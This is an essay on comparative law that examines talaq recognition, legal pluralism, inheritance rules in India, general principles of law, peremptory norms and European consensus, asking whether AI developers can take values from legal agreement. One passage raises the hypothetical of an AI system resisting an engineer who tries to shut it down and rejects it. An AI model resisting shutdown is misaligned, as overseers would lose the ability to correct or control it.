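This comparison is useful because if a court refuses to recognise a talaq, the couple may be divorced in one country and still married in another. Sona discusses these "limping marriages" in *Unilateral Repudiation or Divorce?*, a study of Italy. Such marriages can harm the wife as much as the husband. A judge who rejected every talaq because it looked foreign could leave the wife he meant to protect unable to remarry.

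But the equivalence depends on a very general question. As the questions become more specific, the answers diverge.

| Question | Talaq in classical Islamic law | Typical no-fault divorce in a Western country |
|---|---|---|
| Can a marriage end against one spouse's will? | Yes | Yes |
| Can either spouse bring this about alone? | No, only the husband, unless he has given his wife the power | Yes, by applying for a divorce |
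| Must a court or official take part? | No | Yes |
| What happens to the couple's property? | Each keeps their own, and the wife is owed any unpaid dower | A court can usually divide it |

The matters in the lower rows decided *Aleem v. Aleem*, which reached Maryland's highest court in 2008. After his wife filed for divorce in Maryland, a Pakistani economist at the World Bank went to his country's embassy in Washington and performed a talaq. The couple were fighting over his pension, not over whether to save the marriage, and she could not share the pension if the talaq and Pakistani law governed their divorce.

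According to *Talāq, Sex Equality, and Due Process* (2020), American courts generally accept a foreign divorce as a matter of comity, or respect for other countries' laws, unless it was obtained by fraud or an unfair procedure, or offends the state's public policy. The Maryland judges refused to accept the talaq, partly because only the husband could use it independently, which conflicted with the state constitution's guarantee of equal rights for men and women. The dispute was not about the function that makes talaq and Western divorce equivalent.

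French judges have ruled both ways on whether to recognise repudiation, a divorce by the husband's unilateral decision. In 2001 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted an Algerian repudiation because the wife had been able to put her case and had received money. In 2004 it refused to recognise such divorces, even after a fair hearing, because the husband's power was incompatible with the equality of spouses. In both years a marriage had ended against the wife's will, but in 2004 the judges gave more weight to who held the power to end it.

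A cultural comparatist would say that even the question of equal power leaves out what marriage means to the people involved. Classical Muslim jurists treated marriage as a contract under which the husband owed his wife a dower and maintenance. A talaq made any unpaid dower due, and after the first or second pronouncement the couple could still reconcile. In much of Christian Europe, marriage was for centuries a sacrament that no one could dissolve, and when divorce arrived, only a public authority could grant it. So one tradition treats divorce as the act of a party to a contract, while the other treats it as a change of status that needs public approval. This helps to explain why a husband in one system could act without a court, but it doesn't explain away his wife's inability to do the same.

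Muslim judges, legislators and wives also disagree about who should have the power to end a marriage. The Pakistani judgment that the Oxford Human Rights Hub discusses held that a wife need not settle for khula and was entitled to have a court dissolve her marriage, partly because her husband had taken a second wife. *Expanding Muslim Women's Right to Divorce* (Abbasi, 2026) compares judicial khula in South Asia with the version in Saudi Arabia's 2022 family code, which draws heavily on classical jurisprudence while also reforming it. A comparatist who attributes the husband's power simply to "Islamic culture" mistakes one position in this dispute for a view that all Muslims share.

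### Is comparison impossible or only incomplete?

Some cultural comparatists claim that nobody can compare laws objectively. Legrand has moved toward this view. His later *Foreign Law, the Comparatist, and Culture* treats the place where a law operates as an active part of its meaning, and he now advocates what he calls negative comparative law. Stephenson (2025), in *‘Difference’ and ‘Similarity’ in Comparative Law*, quotes him calling functionalism "a vast equivalency-producing machine" and insisting that there is no objectivity.

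Stephenson thinks such critics misunderstand similarity and difference because they pay too little attention to levels of abstraction. Talaq and no-fault divorce can, without contradiction, be alike at the level of the table's first row and different at the level of its second. He supports this with process-relational philosophy, which regards things as fairly stable patterns within continuing processes rather than fixed objects, and he finds similar ideas in Rabel's early work. A reader can accept the point about levels without the metaphysics. That point is enough to refute the claim that comparison is impossible, since calling two mentalities irreducibly different already involves comparing them, but it does not establish which level matters for a given purpose.

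The Finnish comparatist Jaakko Husa has argued for tolerance between methods, with functional and cultural studies each contributing what the other misses. The two already overlap in practice. Michaels notes that the comparatist Mitchel Lasser describes his work on judicial styles as an analysis of mentalities, but then explains the styles as equivalent ways of keeping judges transparent, accountable and under control. Tolerance helps a developer less than it helps scholars, who can publish both kinds of study, because the developer eventually has to write one instruction and choose a level of abstraction for it.

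A proposal to take values from shared law can survive the claim that comparison is impossible. It has more trouble with the modest claim that outcomes underdetermine values, meaning that several different sets of values could have produced the same results. Adding more countries does not remove this difficulty, as a little probability shows. Let *A* be the view that either spouse should be free to leave a marriage, and *B* the view that only a husband should. Let *E* be the finding that marriages in a certain country can end against one spouse's will. Bayes' rule says how *E* should change the odds that people there hold *A* and not *B*:

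new odds = old odds × P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)

We would expect *E* under either view, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change, even if a developer confirms *E* in every country. To learn which value a law reflects, the developer has to find a question whose answer would differ under *A* and *B*, such as whether a wife can end her marriage on the same terms as her husband.

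## Whose rules count as law when a society has several legal orders?

Even a specific legal question, such as whether a wife can end her marriage on the same terms as her husband, can have two answers in one country. A British Muslim woman who has had both a civil and an Islamic wedding can get a divorce from a civil court. But the Islamic Council of Europe has issued a fatwa, a ruling by a Muslim jurist, which holds that a civil divorce granted at her request leaves her married in Islamic law. A couple can also be married in Islamic law but not under state law. An English appeal court ruled in 2020 that an Islamic ceremony alone creates no marriage under state law, and Tamanaha (2023), in *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences*, reports that over half of Islamic marriages in the United Kingdom are unregistered.

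Scholars call the presence of several legal orders in one society legal pluralism. It is a problem for anyone measuring legal convergence, because using a table with one row per country means assuming that each country has one legal order.

### From living law to strong pluralism

The Austrian jurist Eugen Ehrlich argued in 1913 that people mostly follow what he called living law, the norms that order families, villages, clubs and business partnerships in practice. These norms can differ from statutes. In Bukovina, the Austrian province where he taught, the civil code let older children keep their wages, but peasant fathers collected the money anyway.

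In 1973 the American anthropologist Sally Falk Moore gave a more careful account of how such norms coexist with the state's. She described the "semi-autonomous social field", a setting in which people make rules and can enforce them on one another but are still exposed to outside rules. One of her examples was the New York dress trade. In the busy season, workshops needed longer hours than the union contract allowed. Union representatives overlooked the breach, and owners gave them gifts and favours in return. No law required any of this, but someone who refused to take part would have struggled to stay in business. Moore used the idea to explain why new laws so often fall short of what legislators intended, since they have to compete with obligations that people already have to each other.

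The legal scholar John Griffiths built on both writers in a 1986 essay that divided pluralism into two kinds. Pluralism is weak if the state itself assigns different laws to different groups, as when an Indian court applies Muslim law to a Muslim's estate. It is strong if the orders do not belong to a single system, as with the English court and the Islamic council. Griffiths thought the weak kind left the state in charge and was barely pluralism. Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that this distinction treats the state as a single body with clear boundaries. For example, a chief who owes his post to the government and his authority to custom is hard to classify as inside or outside the state.

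The distinction between weak and strong pluralism is still useful for measurement. A careful reader of statutes can find weak pluralism, because the state has to settle which law applies to whom, but will not find strong pluralism there.

### What a survey of state codes misses

The surveys of property codes and constitutions recorded what states enact, but in many countries most people settle their disputes outside state courts. Tamanaha cites a World Bank paper which found that customary systems cover up to 90% of the population in parts of Africa, and that customary tenure governs 75% of the land in most African countries. He also cites an estimate that 57% of the world's people live in societies that recognise both state and customary law, although many of them may never use customary law. People often prefer custom for practical reasons. A state court may be far away and expensive, and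 may use a language the parties don't speak. It also produces a winner and a loser, who must then go on living in the same village.

Turkey adopted a Swiss-style civil code in 1926. *Legal Pluralism*, a review by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (1988), describes research from the 1970s which found that most of the population still followed customs incompatible with that code. Change came slowly, for instance as more women took family problems to court. For decades, then, Turkey's entry in a table of legal codes would have reflected Swiss ideas about property and family more closely than those of Turkish villagers.

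Counting custom would also change the list of shared rules. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights promises everyone a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, as do many constitutions. Village elders who hear a dispute usually know both families and have a stake in the outcome. Tamanaha explains that they aim for a settlement that restores peace, so they consider past quarrels and future dealings that a judge would exclude. Many villagers may want a fair judge but see no advantage in a detached one. A developer who read only constitutions might miss this and conclude that people everywhere want a detached judge.

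Adding a column for custom is hard because much of the written record of custom comes from colonial governments. Merry describes a study of Senegal in which local intermediaries explained indigenous law to French officials, who accepted the versions closest to their own ideas about land ownership. When the anthropologist Leopold Pospisil returned to the Kapauku of New Guinea, whose law he had studied, he found Dutch administrators using his book to decide what Kapauku law was. State judges today still fit custom into the concepts of state law when they apply it, and scholars distinguish the resulting "judicial customary law" from the "living customary law" of the village.

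### A daughter's share in India

The World Bank maintains a database of the kind a developer might use. It covers 190 economies and began with laws "on the books", adding their implementation in 2024 (World Bank, *Women, Business and the Law 2027 Methodology Handbook*, 2026). An earlier edition included the yes-or-no question: "Do sons and daughters have equal rights to inherit assets from their parents?" (World Bank, 2021).

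In India, the inheritance rules that apply to a family depend on its religion or tribe. The Hindu Succession Act of 1956 covers Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs. Muslims inherit under Islamic law, which a 1937 statute requires courts to apply. Neither statute generally governs the Scheduled Tribes, communities that the constitution specially protects, and many of them follow their own customs.

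| Legal order | What the daughter receives | Equal rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu Succession Act, as amended in 2005 | One half | Yes |
| Muslim personal law | One third, since a son's share is twice a daughter's | No |
| Traditional custom of the Santal in eastern India | Little or no land | No |
| Custom of the Khasi in the north-east, who trace descent through women | Most or all of the ancestral property | No |

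A researcher recording whether daughters in India have equal rights would enter "yes" if coding the law of the largest group, but "no" if every daughter must have them. Both choices are defensible, but "yes" leaves out about 172 million Muslims and 104 million members of Scheduled Tribes, by the 2011 census. "No" puts the Santal and the Khasi in the same category, although Santal custom favours sons and Khasi custom favours daughters.

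Even the Hindu statute has not always given one answer. UNU-WIDER's *WIDER Annual Lecture 25* explains that the 1956 Act gave daughters equal shares in their father's separate property, but only sons had a right from birth in property the family held jointly. Suppose a widower and his son held land jointly. When the father died, the son kept his own half and split his father's half equally with his sister, so he ended up with three quarters of the land and she got one quarter. A researcher reading the Act in 1990 could therefore have concluded either that sons and daughters inherited equally or that they did not. The 2005 amendment gave daughters the same right from birth in joint property.

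UNU-WIDER reports that large gaps in land ownership between men and women remain despite these reforms, because social norms affect whether a woman's claim seems legitimate. If a sister gives up her share to avoid a break with her brothers, Ehrlich would say that the living law of her family still favours sons.

The religious rows cannot simply be copied between countries. Raisa's *Equal Inheritance Rights for Women in Bangladesh* reports that Muslim daughters there receive fixed but smaller shares than sons, while Hindu daughters are excluded even more. In law, Hindu daughters are therefore better off than Muslim daughters in India but worse off in Bangladesh.

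India's second row may also change. Petitioners have asked the Supreme Court to strike down the Muslim inheritance rules as discriminatory. Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026) reports that the court suggested waiting for nine judges to rule on how religious freedom relates to other constitutional rights. Later in September 2026, the court asked the government to respond to one such challenge, according to The New Indian Express' *SC seeks Centre's response to PIL challenging unequal inheritance rights* (2026).

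### Clubs, firms and gangs

A researcher needs a definition of law to decide which rows belong in such a table. Narrow definitions tend to favour states. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a developed legal system combines rules about conduct with secondary rules for recognising, changing and applying them. Customary law mostly lacks a full set of secondary rules, so he regarded it as pre-legal. Tamanaha replies that this result is unsurprising because Hart used state law as his standard.

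Judges have used narrower definitions of law, with much worse results. In 1877 New Zealand's chief justice declared that the Māori had no law, and on that basis dismissed their treaty with Britain and two statutes that recognised their customary property rights. Māori communities continued to live by their customs.

A functional definition, under which law is whatever keeps order in a group, has the opposite fault of including too much. Griffiths defined law as the self-regulation of a semi-autonomous social field and accepted that all social control was then more or less legal. Moore had avoided the word "law" for this reason. Tamanaha's *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* notes that the Italian jurist Santi Romano counted factories, families and criminal gangs as legal orders, and that the American scholar Paul Berman has found law in the way people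 wait in line. Merry asked, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" Griffiths eventually abandoned his definition and wrote in 2006 that sociologists would do better to drop the word "law" from their theories and speak of normative pluralism.

The broad definition especially undermines a search for universal rules. If a gang that makes recruits kill someone counts as a legal order, the ban on killing is no longer universal. A researcher could exclude the gang because its rules are wicked, but would then be finding agreement by removing those who disagree.

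Michaels, who rebuilt the functional method, proposes a middle course in which a set of rules is law in relation to any other legal system that recognises it. Tamanaha objects that Aboriginal Australians had their own property law long before an Australian court acknowledged it in 1992. Under Michaels's test, Māori law would have repeatedly gained and lost its status as law as government policy changed. The test is also a poor way to choose which legal orders to sample, because states routinely recognise one another and would all qualify. They would then decide which customary and religious orders could join them.

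Tamanaha himself treats as law whatever people in a society collectively recognise as law. This includes French law, Jewish law and the customs of a village whose members regard them as law. It excludes Harvard's internal rules because people do not think of them as law, even though Harvard has tribunals and penalties. Bengoetxea (2022), in *Legal institutions and the comparison of legal cultures*, points out that without a single definition, researchers may compare what one culture calls law with what another calls religion. He prefers to define law as "institutional normative order", which allows comparison across cultures but brings back the question of which institutions qualify.

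Tamanaha's test improves on both extremes because it turns a philosophical question into one that interviewers can put to people. But as a sampling rule it is incomplete:

- **Whose recognition counts?** Tamanaha accepts that colonial law was law even while only the colonisers and their officials recognised it. If a small group is enough, it's unclear why a cartel whose members called their code "law" would not qualify.
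- **Where does one order end?** State judges apply Islamic law in Iran, independent jurists interpret it in fatwas, and village tribunals in Indonesia mix it with custom. A researcher could count these as one order, three or several hundred.

The second gap matters because any claim that most legal orders share a rule depends on how many orders there are. Suppose a survey covers the state codes of ten countries, and nine contain a certain rule, so agreement is 90%. If the researcher then adds ten customary orders from the country whose code lacks the rule, and none of them has it either, agreement falls to 45%, although no law has changed. Counting the ten customary orders as one would put agreement at about 82% (9 of 11).

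Sampling disputes would avoid some of this, because researchers wouldn't have to decide beforehand what counts as law. They could choose people at random, ask where they would take a dispute over a parent's land, and record the result they would expect there. This approach also fits von Benda-Beckmann's complaint in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* that the debate is too fixated on the link between law and the state. But the answers would show which rules people expect to face, and those may be rules they resent. Sampling would also give up the authoritative procedure that led Nay to prefer legislation to opinion surveys.

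### The case for counting only state law

The best argument for leaving customary orders out is procedural. A legislature debates bills in public and publishes the result, courts give reasons that others can criticise, and in a democracy voters can remove the lawmakers. Customary tribunals can be open and familiar to everyone present, but Tamanaha notes that many consist entirely of men. In some places, custom denies women land when they divorce or are widowed, or makes a rape victim marry her attacker. A developer who took the elders' account of such a custom as the community's values would leave out the views of some of the people the custom harms most.

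In South Africa, for example, state law gave those people a remedy. In *Bhe* (2004), the Constitutional Court struck down a customary rule under which a man's estate passed to his nearest senior male relative. As *Equal Rights in Inheritance* explains, a statute then gave widows and daughters the same inheritance rights as widowers and sons.

But states can silence the same people. Merry describes research in Indonesia which found that state courts refused to hear women's claims to rice plots because only the official representative of a lineage could sue. Landesa's study of South Asia, *Women's Inheritance Rights*, lists formal laws that defer to custom or religion among the causes of discrimination against women. And the argument from consent does not support a statute that a dictator or a colonial governor imposed.

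So the argument supports testing a legal order's procedures more than it supports favoring states. A developer could ask of any legal order whether the people it binds can find out its rules, object to them and help to change them. South Africa's statute would do well on this test, and some customary councils might do better than some governments. But applying the test would shrink the sample, and it would mean assuming from the start that people should have a say in their laws, a value the developer was supposed to discover through the comparison.

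### Who decides what an AI treats as law?

Ruoxi Li, Sirui Han and Yi-Ke Guo of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argue that developers already make choices of this kind, often without presenting them as legal decisions. Their 2026 article is about model development in Hong Kong, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Li, Han, and Guo on Value Alignment in Hybrid Legal Orders* (2026). Han and Guo have direct experience of this work, having helped to build the Hong Kong language model that *HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as "sovereign" and aligned with regional values.

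Hong Kong has what Li, Han and Guo call a hybrid legal order. Its common law courts give reasons and follow precedent, which leaves uncertain points open to argument, but its national security regime can settle the decisive premises before any argument begins. A developer who aligns a model with "Hong Kong law" must therefore choose between rival ways of interpreting it. Li, Han and Guo call legal value alignment "a constitutional move in miniature" because it decides what the model will treat as law, which values matter and which sources have authority.

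They argue that the result is a legitimacy illusion. Developers can tune a model until its answers sound compliant, coherent and lawyerly. But legitimacy in a divided legal order requires an authorised institution to rank the competing sources and give reasons that the public can contest, and a model can't do that. Developers instead settle the conflict through choices that look merely technical, such as which documents to train on, what score counts as a pass and which questions the model must refuse. One of the article's examples is TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard on the security of generative AI. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that developers have marked as ones to refuse, so whoever marks the questions limits in advance what legal discussion is possible.

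The same thing could happen in India without a security law. Suppose a woman asks an assistant what share of her late father's land is hers, and it answers "half" because most of the Indian inheritance law in its training data concerns the Hindu Succession Act. If she is Muslim or Khasi, the answer is wrong. If the assistant first asks about her religion or community, it will be more accurate, but it will also accept that those facts should decide her share, which the petitioners in the Supreme Court dispute.

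A table of legal agreement can create this illusion on a larger scale. The sentence "Most legal systems give daughters equal shares" depends on an earlier decision about whether Khasi custom is a legal system, although it sounds like a report of what the world's laws have in common. If the developer published which orders were counted and why others were left out, people could at least object. Publishing this would not give the developer the authority to decide, which Li, Han and Guo argue must come from a publicly accountable institution.

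## How have courts and international bodies drawn norms from legal agreement?

Governments have given a few international courts the authority to decide which rules count as law, which AI developers may lack. For about a century, judges on such courts have turned agreement among legal systems into norms that bind states and individuals. Their record is useful because a judge who finds that 80% of countries agree must also decide whether that is enough, and then apply the answer to the parties in a case.

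### Principles common to the world's legal systems

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, usually decides cases under treaties or under custom, which is general practice that states accept as law. Article 38(1)(c) of its Statute also lets it apply "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". The clause dates from 1920, when the drafters of an earlier court's statute included it so that judges could decide cases that treaties and custom didn't cover.

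The clause does not explain how to find such principles. The International Law Commission, a body of experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, has tried to explain this in twelve draft conclusions. Its *General principles of law* (2025) sets out two steps for principles that come from national law. Judges first compare national laws and court decisions to find a principle "common to the various legal systems of the world". They then check whether it can be transposed to international law, which means it must be compatible with a system whose members are mostly states.

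The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members adopted the twelve conclusions on second reading, the final stage, on 27 April 2026, and approved their report with commentaries on 30 July. Governments began discussing that report in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The conclusions guide judges but do not bind them.

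They also replace "civilized nations" with "community of nations". Oyarzábal (2025) calls the old term anachronistic in *General principles of law*, his statement as chair of the committee that drafted the text. The new term still refers mainly to states. The views of campaign groups can provide context but do not count as recognition. Because judges compare national legal systems, a village custom that no state court applies would probably not count either.

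The Commission recognises a second kind of principle, which forms within international law itself. To identify one, judges ask whether the community of nations regards it as "intrinsic" to the international system, and they do not need to survey national laws. Commenting on an earlier draft, the UAE Mission to the UN objected that such principles are hard to tell apart from custom.

### How many countries make a wide sample?

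The International Law Commission requires a comparison that is "wide and representative, including the different regions of the world", but it sets no minimum number of countries. In a 2020 report to the Commission, its special rapporteur on the subject, Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, collected comparisons that governments and judges had made. The table lists some of them.

| Case | Proposed principle | Legal systems compared | Result |
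|---|---|---|---|
| *Right of Passage* (1960) | A state may cross foreign land to reach its own enclave | 64 | The court decided the case on other grounds |
| *Amco v. Indonesia* (1984) | Parties must keep their agreements | 4 | Accepted |
| *Erdemović* (1997) | Duress excuses the killing of innocent people | 29 | Rejected |
| *Lubanga* (2007) | Lawyers may go over testimony with witnesses before trial | 2 | Rejected |
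| *Comoros* (2018) | Parties to a case must obey the court's decisions | 3 | Accepted |

The number of legal systems surveyed does not reliably predict whether a tribunal will accept a principle. In *Right of Passage*, Portugal's lawyers surveyed 64 legal systems, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the principle they proposed. In *Amco*, the arbitrators accepted a principle on the basis of four systems, those of France, the United States, Libya and Saudi Arabia.

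Judges seem to want little evidence for principles that nobody doubts. This is reasonable, since nobody expects to find a country whose law lets people ignore their contracts whenever they like. But the evidence from four countries in *Amco* did little to establish the principle, because the arbitrators could have predicted what they would find.

The most literal count in Vázquez-Bermúdez's collection comes from a national court. In 2016 the Supreme Court of the Philippines considered whether a foundling was a citizen by birth. The chief justice noted that 166 of 189 countries surveyed, or about 88%, recognised foundlings as citizens. Relying partly on this, the court found a general principle that a foundling's parents are presumed to be nationals of the country where the child was found. The count showed agreement on the outcome but not quite on this rule, because a country can make foundlings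 citizens without presuming anything about their parents.

Representative sampling is also harder than the Commission's phrase suggests. In government comments published by the International Law Commission (2025), Brazil argued that a sample without linguistic diversity is not representative. Two judges in *Erdemović* admitted that they had surveyed the jurisdictions whose case law was, "as a practical matter, accessible to us". An AI model that reads many languages could survey more jurisdictions, but it would still be limited to countries that publish their judgments.

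### One survey, two answers

*Erdemović* also shows how much judges can disagree after the survey is finished. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, had helped shoot hundreds of unarmed men after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995. He said he would have been shot himself if he had refused. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether such a threat was a complete defence, and its statute did not settle the question.

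Judges Gabrielle McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah found that civil law countries generally accept duress as a defence to any crime, while common law countries generally exclude murder. They concluded that no common rule covered the killing of innocent people, and decided on policy grounds that duress should not excuse soldiers who did so. Judge Ninian Stephen disagreed, reasoning that because legal systems everywhere accept duress in general, that was the principle and the common law's rule on murder was an exception to it. The tribunal rejected the defence by three votes to two.

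The ban on killing is the strongest candidate for a legal universal, but it could not settle whether a man may kill to save his own life. More data could not have settled the question either, because both sides accepted the same facts about national law and disagreed about whether the principle lay in the general rule or in its exceptions.

Trial judges at the same tribunal changed its definition of rape in a similar way. In *Furundžija* (1998) they compared 17 legal systems and defined the crime by force, threats or coercion. In *Kunarac* (2001) another panel compared 32 and decided that they all protected sexual autonomy, so lack of consent was enough. National laws had changed little in between. The second panel said it was looking for basic principles, not a provision that most countries had adopted. Its definition is probably better, partly because it explains why force matters, but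 the judges found it by asking what purpose the laws served.

### Does the principle fit its new setting?

A principle may not be transposable to international law, however many countries share it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Germany argued that each coastal state should get a "just and equitable share" of the seabed, an idea of fairness it claimed was inherent in all legal systems. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument. A fair share makes sense if people are dividing something they own together, but under the law of the sea each state already had rights in the shelf extending from its own land, and the only question was where the boundaries lay.

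India had made a similar argument against Portugal, which cited 64 legal systems to show that many countries let a landowner cross a neighbour's field to reach an enclosed plot. India replied that a state's sovereignty over territory is not like a person's ownership of a field.

This second step would matter at least as much for a value target, because legislatures wrote nearly all existing law for human beings. For example, legal systems generally allow people to use force in self-defence, but that does not mean an AI system may resist an engineer who tries to shut it down. A developer would need to check whether each shared rule depends on its subjects being human, and could not do so by surveying laws.

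The principles that have passed both steps are mostly modest. Courts and arbitrators have accepted that a final judgment binds the parties, that judges may rely on indirect evidence, that people must keep agreements and that a debtor who pays late owes compensation. Investment tribunals have added the protection of legitimate expectations, such as those created by a government's promises to a foreign company. The UAE Mission to the UN says that the International Court of Justice has very rarely used general principles, and mainly for procedural rules. Principles of this kind help keep trials fair and markets reliable, but they offer little guidance on what people should want from either.

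### Norms that no treaty can override

States can normally agree to replace one rule of international law with another, but not if the rule is a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens* (Latin for "compelling law"). For example, a treaty between two governments to trade in slaves would be void.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) set out a test for identifying these norms. A norm must first belong to general international law, usually as custom. States must then accept that it allows no exceptions and that only another peremptory norm can change it. This acceptance must come from "a very large and representative majority of States", though it need not be unanimous. Evidence of acceptance can include government statements, constitutions, legislation, court decisions, treaties and UN resolutions.

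Peremptory norms require a different kind of agreement from general principles. A hundred criminal codes against theft would be good evidence that states condemn theft, but not that they believe no treaty may override the ban. The acceptance test requires states to accept a norm's status as well as its content, which helps explain why so few norms pass.

An annex to the conclusions lists eight norms. Six are prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, and the right of peoples to self-determination. The Commission says the list is not exhaustive.

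The Commission compiled the eight norms in the annex from those it had called peremptory in earlier work, without applying the acceptance test. The annex is therefore not evidence that the test works, although all eight may well pass it, and it would be surprising if the ban on slavery did not. The annex still looks like the best list available for anyone who wants values with wide support.

Governments were divided about the results. In 2022 the General Assembly could not agree on a response and postponed the matter. *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* links this failure to the annex, particularly the inclusion of self-determination. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly (2023) took note of both the conclusions and the "range of comments" governments had made about them. In one debate, according to a United Nations summary, India complained that international law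 does not define some of the listed norms well and that states interpret them differently. States could therefore all agree that peoples have a right to self-determination while disagreeing about which groups count as peoples.

The Holy See Mission's *UNGA 77* objects that the Commission describes peremptory norms as reflecting fundamental values but tells lawyers to identify them by examining what states accept. The Holy See also asks who decides whether a majority is "very large" or "representative", and why the majority should disregard a state that has objected all along.

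A fairly good answer to the last question is that South Africa's apartheid government could otherwise have exempted itself from the ban on apartheid. But this answer relies on the judgement that apartheid was wrong. Counting states can show that South Africa was isolated, but a state can be isolated without being mistaken.

### How European consensus works

The European Court of Human Rights uses legal agreement more often than either UN procedure does. It hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that now binds 46 states. Much of the treaty is very general. Article 8, for example, protects private life but lets a state interfere when doing so is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as protecting health or morals.

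The European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some room to decide what is necessary, which it calls the margin of appreciation. Its size depends partly on how important the right is to the person and whether European states agree. Judges usually work from a survey of the member states' laws. The margin is narrower for a state that keeps a restriction most others have abandoned, and wider when states are divided. The Court has never fixed the number of states that make a consensus.

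In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), for example, a gay man challenged a Northern Ireland law that made sex between men a crime. The Court observed that the great majority of member states no longer thought it necessary to punish it. The Court ruled in his favour, although many people in Northern Ireland opposed reform.

### *A, B and C v. Ireland*

Consensus had much less effect in *A, B and C v. Ireland*, which the Court's 17-judge Grand Chamber decided in December 2010. Three women living in Ireland had travelled to England for abortions in 2005. A was poor, had a history of alcoholism and depression, and had four young children in foster care. She feared that another baby would ruin her chances of getting them back. B did not want to raise a child alone. C was in remission from a rare cancer, worried that pregnancy would cause a relapse, and could not get clear medical advice about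 the risk.

Irish law made abortion a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A 1983 referendum gave the unborn a constitutional right to life equal to the mother's. In 1992, the Supreme Court ruled that a woman could have an abortion if there was a real and substantial risk to her life, but not if the risk was only to her health. Later that year, voters approved amendments that protected women's freedom to travel abroad for an abortion and to get information about services there.

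The European Court held that Article 8 contains no right to abortion. But Ireland's ban interfered with the private lives of the applicants A and B, so Ireland had to justify it. A could have had an abortion on grounds of health and well-being in about 40 of the 47 states that were then members, and B on grounds of well-being in about 35. Some 30 states allowed abortion on request, within time limits, and only three had stricter laws than Ireland. The Court accepted that this was a consensus among a substantial majority of states.

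The court still ruled against A and B, by 11 votes to 6. The majority reasoned that European states had no consensus on when life begins, so each state had a wide margin on that question. Because it considered the interests of the fetus and the mother inseparable, it held that the state must also have a wide margin in balancing them. The majority also gave weight to the "profound moral views of the Irish people" and to women's lawful option of traveling abroad.

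The Court ruled unanimously for C, on a narrower point. Irish law already entitled her to an abortion if the pregnancy endangered her life, but the state had provided no workable procedure for determining whether it did. A woman or doctor who misjudged the danger risked prosecution. The Court awarded C €15,000.

The six dissenting judges objected that the majority had answered a different question, about when life begins. They argued that states can agree that a woman's health and well-being can outweigh the protection of a fetus without agreeing on when life begins, and that most states did agree on this. The dissenters called it "a real and dangerous new departure" to let one country's moral views override a European consensus.

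They seem right about what the states had agreed on. The 40 states agreed on an outcome but not on the reason for it, and the majority of the judges in effect required agreement on the reason. If judges always did this, they would rarely find a consensus on anything controversial. Irish opinion was also less settled than the judgment implied. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

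### Does consensus let majorities define rights?

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti criticised the Court's approach in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999). He argued that a wide margin is inappropriate where a national majority conflicts with a minority. Majorities control legislatures, and the Court counts the laws they pass, so a minority that loses in most of Europe's parliaments may also lose in a court that exists partly to protect it.

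The legal philosopher George Letsas makes a more basic objection in *A Theory of Interpretation of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2007). He argues that the moral preferences of a majority, whether in one country or across Europe, cannot determine what rights people have, because people have rights so that what they may do does not depend on whether most others approve.

Two cases about same-sex couples show how the European Court of Human Rights can reach a different result when more states agree. In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), the applicants complained that Austria had been too slow to offer couples like them legal recognition. The Court ruled against them, partly because most member states still offered none. In *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), the couples had much the same interest, but the Court counted 30 states that offered recognition and held that Russia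 had to provide some form of it.

Russia had argued that most Russians disapproved of same-sex relationships. The Court replied that a minority's rights can't depend on whether the majority accepts them. That reply is hard to reconcile with the weight the Court gave to Irish opinion in *A, B and C*. One difference is that the Court saw a competing interest in the Irish case, the protection of unborn life, and nothing comparable in the Russian one. That may justify the different results, but it is a judgement about what was at stake. The number of states doesn't explain the results, since A lost with a count of 40, which was higher than the count of 30 that helped the Russian applicants win.

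Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou's *European Consensus and the Legitimacy of the European Court of Human Rights* (2015) defends the Court's use of consensus among European states. The Court depends on governments to carry out its judgments, and it often has to apply a convention written in 1950 to matters its drafters never considered. By pointing to consensus, it can show that a new obligation rests on what European states have already chosen for themselves, and not only on the judges' opinion. Dzehtsiarou treats consensus as a presumption that good reasons can rebut, which leaves room for a minority with a strong claim.

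*Dudgeon* supports him, because the foreign majority in that case helped a man whom the local majority would have left at risk of prosecution. Benvenisti's objection is strongest for groups that are unpopular nearly everywhere, because they have no friendly majority abroad to appeal to. Dzehtsiarou's argument explains why governments might accept a ruling, but it doesn't settle whether agreement also gives them a moral reason to accept it.

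### How much came from the counting?

The three procedures differ in what they produce and in where the judgement enters.

| | General principles | Peremptory norms | European consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | National laws and judgments | What states say and do about a norm's status | Laws of the member states |
| Agreement required | Wide and representative, with no fixed number | A very large and representative majority | Often a substantial majority, with no fixed number |
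| Norms produced | No official list; mostly procedure and basic obligations | Eight in the annex | None directly; a wider or narrower margin in each case |
| Level of detail | Moderate | Low | High, once the Court has decided the case |
| Main judgements added | How general the principle is, and whether it fits international law | Which norms to list, and what each one covers | Which question to compare, and how much weight the answer has |

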